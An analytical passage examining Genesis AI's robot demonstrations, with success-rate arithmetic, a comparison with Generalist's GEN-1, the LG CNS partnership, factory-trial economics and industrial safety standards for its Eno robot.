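Genesis AI told Business Insider that many individual steps succeed 90 to 95% of the time, according to Notebookcheck. Cracking an egg with one hand and moving the chopped tomato with a knife succeed about 50 to 60% of the time. eWeek, also citing Business Insider, gives the higher range for most of the cooking steps and says the lower range describes the robot's performance during filming.

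Notebookcheck's introduction gives 60 to 70% as the success rate for difficult tasks, but the body of the article gives that range for speed, as does Particle.news. The figure in the introduction is probably the speed, mislabeled as a success rate.

These reports give percentages without the number of attempts. If the robot cracked 11 of 20 eggs, for example, its true success rate could plausibly be between 34% and 74%.

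The rates for single steps make a perfect meal unlikely. Suppose the meal has 18 steps that each succeed 95% of the time and two that succeed 55% of the time. If failures are independent and the robot never retries a step, the chance of a flawless run is:

0.95¹⁸ × 0.55² ≈ 0.397 × 0.303 ≈ 0.12

A 12% success rate is about one run in eight. With the lower end of each reported range, 90% and 50%, the rate falls to less than 4%, or one run in 27. Either rate would be workable for filming. At 12%, a film crew would need about eight takes on average, or half an hour of robot time plus cleaning up, but a restaurant would throw away seven omelettes for every one it served and could not stay in business.

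Failures may not be independent. If a camera slips out of position, it may spoil several steps of the same run without affecting other runs. More runs would then be flawless at the same success rates for each step, but at most 55%, because the egg step alone fails in 45% of runs.

Retries help much more. If the robot notices every failure and can try each step once more, a step with success rate *p* now fails only when both attempts fail:

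Success with one retry = 1 − (1 − p)²

If the robot can retry each failed step once, the success rate rises from 95% to 99.75% on the easier steps and from 55% to about 80% on the two hard ones, and the chance of finishing the meal rises to about 61%. But not every mistake can be undone. The robot can scoop up spilled tomato, but if it breaks an egg onto the worktop, it needs another egg to try again. If it can retry everything except the egg, it finishes about 42% of the time. Rivière and Denain also note that food keeps cooking while a robot corrects itself. If Genesis AI already counted a step as a success when the robot got it right on the second try, the 12% figure includes some of the benefit of retrying.

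Mistakes are easier to correct with the Rubik's Cube. The solver chooses moves as the robot goes along, so it can presumably plan a new route after a wrong turn. Any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 turns or fewer. If each attempt at a turn succeeds 95% of the time and failures do no harm, the robot would need about 21 attempts to make 20 turns. The chance of completing a long task therefore depends more on how many steps the robot can't undo than on the total number of steps.

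For a 20-step job with no chance to retry, a robot would need a success rate of about 99.95% on each step to finish 99% of runs. The press release describes the filmed performance as having "human-level control and accuracy". That may be fair for some of the steps, but not for the egg, where the robot failed nearly half the time, far more often than a skilled cook would.

### Which hand the videos show

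The press release announced GENE-26.5 with a "proprietary dexterous robotic hand" and said the video showed "Genesis AI's robotic system", so most readers would assume that the company's own hand did the cooking. AIChief's *Khosla-backed robotics startup Genesis AI has gone full-stack, demo shows*, a republished TechCrunch report, states outright that Genesis AI designed the hands in the video.

The technical post contradicts this. It says GENE-26.5 "currently runs on a hardware platform" that is already highly dexterous but could be closer to the human hand, and calls Genesis Hand 1.0 the next step. It also says all the tasks used the same hardware platform. The post's footage of Genesis Hand 1.0 is separate from the task videos and shows the hand in motion and beside a human hand.

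The post is more believable than the news report because it is specific and makes the company's hardware look less advanced. The hand in the task videos was therefore almost certainly not Genesis Hand 1.0.

Some viewers identified the filmed hand as one made by Wuji. This is plausible because Genesis World supports the Wuji hand, but it also supports another maker's hand. Neither the post nor the press release names the filmed hand. The speaker at a Genesis AI talk the day after Eno's launch showed the same demonstrations and then described the company's own hand, but did not say which hand was in the videos.

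The robot arms also came from an outside supplier, so the demonstrations tested GENE and the company's controller on third-party hardware. The videos don't show Eno or its hands.

If GENE can already crack some eggs with a less human-like hand, it may do better with Eno's, which is closer to a human hand. But changing the hand can also hurt a model's performance, as it did in AgiBot's simulated tests of π0.5. Genesis AI could show which happens here by repeating the cooking task with Genesis Hand 1.0 and publishing the success rates for both hands.

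### GEN-1 and the 99% figure

Generalist AI took a different approach to its demonstrations by having its robots repeat simpler jobs many times. The company's launch post, Generalist's *GEN-1* (2026), covers six tasks, including kitting, which means putting together sets of parts:

| Task | Length of the run without intervention | GEN-0's success rate | GEN-1's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | Over 200 times | 50% | 99% |
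| Folding boxes | Over 200 times | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | Over 100 times | 62% | 99% |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 times | – | – |
| Packing blocks | Over 1,800 times | – | – |
| Kitting car parts | Over an hour | – | – |

GEN-0 is Generalist's previous model. The company also reports average success rates of 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. The three GEN-0 rates in the table average 64%, so the 99% average appears to cover only the vacuum, box and phone tasks. Generalist measured the rates itself and doesn't say how many trials each is based on.

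The long runs are also useful evidence, though they don't necessarily mean that every attempt succeeded. A robot with a 99% success rate has a 13% chance of 200 successes in a row, and about a one in 70 million chance of 1,800. Either GEN-1 packs blocks far more reliably than 99%, or a run without intervention can include mistakes that nobody had to fix. The second is possible, since Rivière and Denain describe a 24-hour run in which a Dyna Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins with no human intervention and a 99.4% success rate, which implies about five bad napkins.

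Even so, GEN-1's results are much closer to what a factory needs than one successful take of each task. The model folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models, and can work faster than the demonstrations it learned from. Like GENE, it needed only about an hour of robot data per task. Its base model had learned from half a million hours of human activity, two and a half times as much data as Genesis AI had collected by May.

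The comparison doesn't prove that GEN-1 is the better model, because the tasks are so different. Folding the same type of box 200 times repeats one short task with familiar objects, and Generalist itself calls its tasks simple. The company also acknowledges that GEN-1 falls short of 99% on some tasks. Generalist has published no success rate for cracking an egg, and Genesis AI has published none for folding boxes. A fair test would have both models do the same tasks, with the same amount of training and number of attempts.

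In August, Generalist AI reduced the training that some new tasks require. Its GEN-1.5 model can attempt a short task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without fine-tuning, according to Li (2026) in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*. In one example, researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot used that instead. The company says such a demonstration mostly brings out a skill the model nearly has already. One demonstration would probably not be enough for handling a pipette or an egg, but an hour of robot data now seems like a lot for an easy task.

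### From possible to dependable

A genuine video proves that a robot has done a task at least once. That was worth proving in May because, according to Genesis AI, many people thought robot hands couldn't do such tasks.

The roboticist Benjie Holson designed a set of hard challenges for robots, including frying an egg and serving it on a plate, and expected the most difficult to take a year or more. He told Scientific American that robots completed almost all of them within three months. But Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average at the challenges they attempted, according to Rivière and Denain.

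Viewers can't easily judge how often a robot succeeds from a video its maker chose. If a company films 50 takes and publishes the best, a robot that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of producing at least one successful take, and that take may look just like one from a robot that rarely fails. Genesis AI doesn't say in its post how many takes it filmed.

Genesis AI ran 200 attempts per task when it checked its simulator, so it knows how to measure success rates properly. Doing the same for the four-minute omelette would take more than 13 hours of cooking and a few hundred eggs. If the true rate of flawless runs were 12%, 200 attempts would be enough to estimate it to within about 5 percentage points.

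## Customer trials and production plans

Marchandon and Sterling reported that in November 2026 Genesis AI was testing a small number of Eno robots with customers. The company has published no results, including how many tasks the robots completed, how often they failed or how often a person had to help, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether Eno is reliable.

A Forbes reporter who saw a prototype in San Carlos provided the closest thing to an outside account of Eno at work. According to Humanoid Guide, the robot bundled wires and wrapped them in electrical tape, fumbling at one point and then recovering. It also transferred liquid, capped a tube and loaded it into a centrifuge, using laboratory equipment that the team said it had not modified. The recovery is encouraging because a robot that corrects its own mistakes needs less help. But Genesis AI chose the tasks and the location, and both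 tasks closely resemble ones in its May videos.

### Ten robots or dozens

Reports from June differ on how many robots the company had built. Zhou told Fast Company Middle East that the first production batch was roughly ten units, made in China. Vivian Sun, the company's vice president of commercial and strategy, told Reuters the number was in the "dozens", Marchandon and Lo Nostro report in *French startup bets on non-humanoid design in crowded AI robot race*. Both could be right if Sun included earlier prototypes. Neither figure shows how many robots customers had. Sun also said that production would increase in the second half of 2026, but the company has not given a newer total.

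On its product page *Eno* (2026), which has a waitlist for customers, Genesis AI writes that the robot "operates reliably across factories, laboratories, hospitals, and homes". The same page shows that the company was still planning to begin customer deployments by the end of the year, so the reliability claim can only describe an aim.

### The agreement with LG CNS

LG CNS is the IT services arm of the South Korean LG Group. *LG CNS to Develop Commercial Model for General-Purpose Robots with Genesis AI* (Shin, 2026) describes its job in the partnership as system integration, which means connecting the robots to a customer's existing processes. For example, a robot that packs orders needs to receive each order from the warehouse's software and signal when the box is ready for the conveyor.

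Genesis AI's *Partnering with LG CNS to Scale General-Purpose Robotics Across Enterprise Operations* (2026) sets out the plan, which starts in 2026:

1. The two companies assess possible uses among LG CNS's customers, including other LG companies, and decide which to try first. They then write a rollout plan together.
2. They run a pilot.
3. They use the pilot to develop a joint deployment method. It covers documenting the customer's workflow, collecting data, training the model further for the job and checking the results.
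4. They roll the robots out to LG affiliates and other LG CNS customers in manufacturing, logistics and other labour-intensive work.

The work begins in the United States, at LG's operations and with LG CNS's industrial customers, and may later extend to other countries. Genesis AI has not said which stage the work has reached.

LG CNS says it has signed a long-term strategic partnership. But Genesis AI describes the stages as plans and discloses no order size, price, pilot date or commitment to buy. Under the public terms, LG could complete the assessment without ordering any Eno robots.

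LG CNS also has other robots to choose from. It invested in Skild AI in June 2025 and took a stake in Dexmate, which makes a wheeled humanoid, in March 2026, according to The Investor. Its chief executive, Hyun Shin-gyoon, said the company sources "whichever robots fit the site". This makes sense for an integrator, which earns money from making the whole installation work and does not need any one supplier's robot to succeed.

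Other parts of LG are developing their own robots. According to 박 (2026), in *LG·엔비디아 휴머노이드 내년 1분기 출격…美공장에 투입*, LG Electronics planned to put its wheeled robot, CLOiD, on a washing-machine line in Tennessee before the end of 2026, and LG is building a two-legged humanoid with Nvidia technology for early 2027. 서 (2026) reported in *LG 로봇, 연구실 벗어나 美·韓 공장 투입…'원LG' 상용화 시험대* that by late October LG was moving its robots from research sites into American and Korean production. Eno may therefore have to compete with LG's own robot for work in LG's factories. Eno's hands could be an advantage if they can do jobs that CLOiD can't.

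LG CNS does not expect quick returns either. It was running more than 20 robot trials in spring 2026, in industries including electronics, batteries and shipbuilding. Asked when these would produce revenue, Lee Joon-ho, who heads its logistics division, said meaningful results were about one to two years away. He was talking about all the trials, not Eno in particular.

### The June and November schedules

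In June, Genesis AI planned to begin production and "targeted customer deployments" by the end of 2026. In November, Zhou said he expected a wider customer rollout in 2027. These seem to be two stages of one plan rather than a delay. Zhou told Fast Company in June that serious large-scale deployment would require about a year and a half of development, or until about the end of 2027. He wanted to use the first deployments to make the robot more reliable.

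LG CNS has a similar timetable. On its July earnings call, it said it would focus on trials and reference cases this year and expand its robot business from 2027 (Shin, 2026, *LG CNS to Provide ‘Robot Data Factory’ to LGELECTRONICS*).

Genesis AI had met the deployment part of its 2026 target by November if a supervised test with a customer counts as a deployment. A stricter definition would require the robot to do paid work that the customer relies on, and there is no public evidence that it has.

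It is harder to tell whether production is on schedule. In June, the company planned to move assembly out of China later in 2026. Zhou thought the company could set up an American assembly line fairly soon but would need longer to move the supply chain, because China dominates it. In November, he still described an American supply chain and American contract manufacturers (factories that build other companies' products) as plans. An Eno assembled in the United States could keep using Chinese parts for years.

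Zhou also said the company would look for customers in the United States before expanding more broadly in Europe. This is a change of emphasis from May, when the company was in advanced talks with potential customers in France, Germany and Italy, according to Dawn. Those talks may have continued, but the company has not announced a European customer. Starting in the United States makes it easier for engineers in San Carlos to reach a factory when a robot breaks down.

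Genesis AI is targeting manufacturing, logistics and laboratories first, then hotels and hospitals, and finally homes and outdoor work. Zhou has also mentioned car production lines with complex wire harnessing. Fast Company wrote in June that the first site would be a laboratory, but Dina reported in November that deployment would start in factories and warehouses.

The general order makes sense. A factory can train its staff, keep the floor clear and give the robot the same job all day. Hotels are harder because guests have no training and each room is messy in a slightly different way. Homes are harder still, because a household can't keep a technician nearby.

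### What a factory trial has to measure

A factory manager testing Eno needs to know how many cycles it performs per hour, how many fail, how often people intervene, how long the robot stands idle and what each finished task costs. A cycle is one complete repetition of a job, such as moving a part from a tray to a box.

A robot that runs nonstop at 30 seconds per cycle makes 960 attempts in an eight-hour shift (8 × 3,600 / 30). Of these, 48 fail at a 95% success rate and about 10 fail at 99%.

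Failures also take time. If each one stops the robot for two minutes while a worker fixes the problem, the average attempt at a 95% success rate takes 36 seconds (30 + 0.05 × 120). The robot then makes only 800 attempts per shift, and 760 of them succeed.

| Success rate | Failures in 960 attempts | Running time between failures | Successes per shift, with stops | Worker's time per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
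| 95% | 48 | 10 minutes | 760 | 80 minutes |
| 99% | About 10 | 50 minutes | 914 | 18 minutes |
| 99.9% | About 1 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 955 | 2 minutes |

At 95%, a worker who did nothing else could in theory look after six robots (480 / 80), and at 99%, 26. The real numbers would be lower because several robots sometimes fail at once. A worker with another job nearby will probably notice the interruptions more than the total time, since stopping every ten minutes makes it hard to get anything else done.

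The count of interventions has to include remote ones. If an operator in another city takes over for 20 seconds whenever the robot gets stuck, factory staff see a robot that never seems to fail, but someone still has to pay the operator.

Idle time includes charging as well as breakdowns. If Eno's battery lasts four to six hours and takes an hour to recharge (an assumed figure), Eno loses 120 work cycles in each eight-hour shift unless staff can swap the battery.

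A robot's speed can matter as much as whether it completes the task. In spring 2026, LG CNS demonstrated robots from four makers working together without remote control. Passing one box between two robots two or three metres apart took about 90 seconds. At that pace, they would move 40 boxes an hour, even with no drops.

A handful of robots is enough for a useful trial. Five robots working one shift a day for 20 days could attempt a 30-second job up to 96,000 times, which would measure the success rate on that job very precisely. But they would run for only 800 hours in total. If a serious fault occurs at random about once every 1,000 hours, there is a 45% chance that it won't occur during the trial. Genesis AI needs more robots or a longer trial to find out how long the hands last.

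### When a robot pays for itself

A robot breaks even when the labour it saves over its life covers everything it costs. The highest price a customer can pay without losing money is:

K = L × [w(N/n − h) − M − D]

Here *K* is the price of the robot and its installation, *L* is its useful life in years, and *w* is the full cost of an hour of a worker's time. *N* is the number of tasks the robot completes in a year, and *n* is the number a person completes in an hour, so *N/n* is the hours of human work the robot replaces each year. *h* is the hours of human help it needs per year, *M* is the yearly cost of maintenance, software and power, and *D* is the yearly cost of the goods it damages.

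The inputs for this example are all assumptions:

- The robot works one shift a day, 250 days a year, for three years.
- It takes 30 seconds per cycle, and each failure takes a worker two minutes to fix.
- A person does the task in 20 seconds, which fits the company's estimate that its robot moves at 60 to 70% of human speed.
- An hour of a worker's time costs $30.
- Maintenance, software and power cost $10,000 a year.

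| | 95% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours replaced per shift | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Hours of human help per shift | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Labour saved per year | $21,700 | $35,800 |
| Break-even price if failures damage nothing | $35,000 | $77,000 |
| Break-even price if each failure ruins $1 of goods | $5,000 | $70,000 |

Raising the success rate by four percentage points more than doubles what the customer can afford to pay, even if failures damage nothing. If each failure ruins a one-dollar part, the robot with 95% success is hardly worth installing. The 90 to 95% success rate that Genesis AI reported for many of its cooking steps would therefore be too low for much factory work, unless the robot can correct its own mistakes.

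A second daily shift would also raise the break-even price at 99% to about $185,000, if failures damage nothing and yearly costs stay the same. Those costs would probably rise, though, because twice the work would wear the hands out sooner.

The $50,000 annual charge per robot from the earlier valuation example would be too high for a customer running one shift here. It could be reasonable for a customer running two shifts, or for a laboratory where skilled work costs much more than $30 an hour.

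### Trials of other robots

AgiBot has published more about a factory trial than Genesis AI has. From 23 to 28 June 2026, eight AgiBot robots worked around the clock on a tablet production line at Longcheer Technology in Nanchang, China. They loaded, unloaded and moved parts with 1 mm accuracy, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), which draws on an interview with AgiBot executives.

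If all eight robots ran for six full days, they worked a combined 1,152 hours, which is a serious test of endurance. However, the only success rate AgiBot gave, 100%, is for telling good products from defective ones, not for handling parts correctly. The executives gave no figures for output, stoppages or human help, so a factory manager couldn't calculate the cost per task.

AgiBot's figures for set-up time may be more useful to Genesis AI. The first workstation took about four months to go live, but later copies took one to two weeks. If Eno follows the same pattern, the joint method that Genesis AI and LG CNS want to develop could save a lot of money, because installation is part of the price in the break-even formula. The saving would be smaller if each LG site needed Eno for a different job.

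Zhan Kun, who runs AgiBot's supply chain, said the main obstacle to using robots on a large scale was finding more jobs where they make commercial sense, not manufacturing capacity. AgiBot had made 15,000 robots by June, so he is well placed to judge. His view supports Genesis AI's decision to begin the LG CNS partnership by choosing uses for its robots.

Google DeepMind reported a clearer success rate in November. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. This directly measures how well a general-purpose model handled parts on a real line, but it doesn't show how fast the robot worked or who dealt with the other 4%. If each attempt took 30 seconds, the robot would make 960 attempts in eight hours and fail about 38 times.

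In both trials, the developer reported its own results. The results still show that robots of this general kind can do simple handling on working production lines in 2026, which makes Genesis AI's plan more believable. They do not show that Eno can, and neither trial involved a task as delicate as wrapping a wire harness.

### Safety rules

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot and applies to the manufacturer. The second covers the complete installation, including the tools, the workpiece and the surroundings, and applies to the integrator. For an Eno at an LG site, the manufacturer and integrator would normally be Genesis AI and LG CNS, respectively. The second part is necessary because the danger depends on the job. For example, an arm that is harmless when carrying a towel may be dangerous when carrying a knife.

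The standard allows several ways of protecting people. A fence can keep them out, or sensors can stop the robot when someone comes near. The robot can also limit its force so that contact injures no one. Eno's back-drivable fingers may help limit force, but its arms and moving base would have to meet the same requirement.

Suppose Eno relies on sensors and needs half a second to detect a person and stop. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the robot has to react while the person is still farther away than that, with an extra margin for its own movement. Braking harder shortens the stopping distance, but a tall robot on a small base can tip over. It begins to tip when its deceleration exceeds g × b/h, where *g* is gravity, *b* is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels and *h* is the height of the centre of mass. With assumed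 values of 0.25 m for *b* and 0.8 m for *h*, the limit is about 3 metres per second squared. Genesis AI could make Eno safer by having it fold its tower before it drives. If folding lowered the centre of mass to 0.4 m, the robot could brake twice as hard before tipping.

ISO 10218 is voluntary, although customers, insurers and regulators often expect robots to meet it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which is legally binding, is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, so it will probably cover Eno by the time Genesis AI expands in Europe. It requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks, document how they have dealt with them and put a CE mark on the machine.

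Manufacturers can do this assessment themselves for many machines, but an outside body must be involved if a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, such as deciding when to stop for a person. Genesis AI advertises Eno as learning continuously, so this rule could apply if GENE made such decisions. The company could probably avoid the rule by giving those decisions to a separate, conventional controller that limits speed and force regardless of GENE's commands. This would also be better engineering, because engineers can test such a controller far more thoroughly than a large trained model.

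Genesis AI mentions neither set of rules, nor any safety certification, in its launch text for Eno or its announcement with LG CNS. The current tests may still be safe, because a prototype can work behind a fence or under supervision before it is ready for sale. But Genesis AI and its customers would have to settle the questions of compliance and certification before Eno could work unsupervised beside people.
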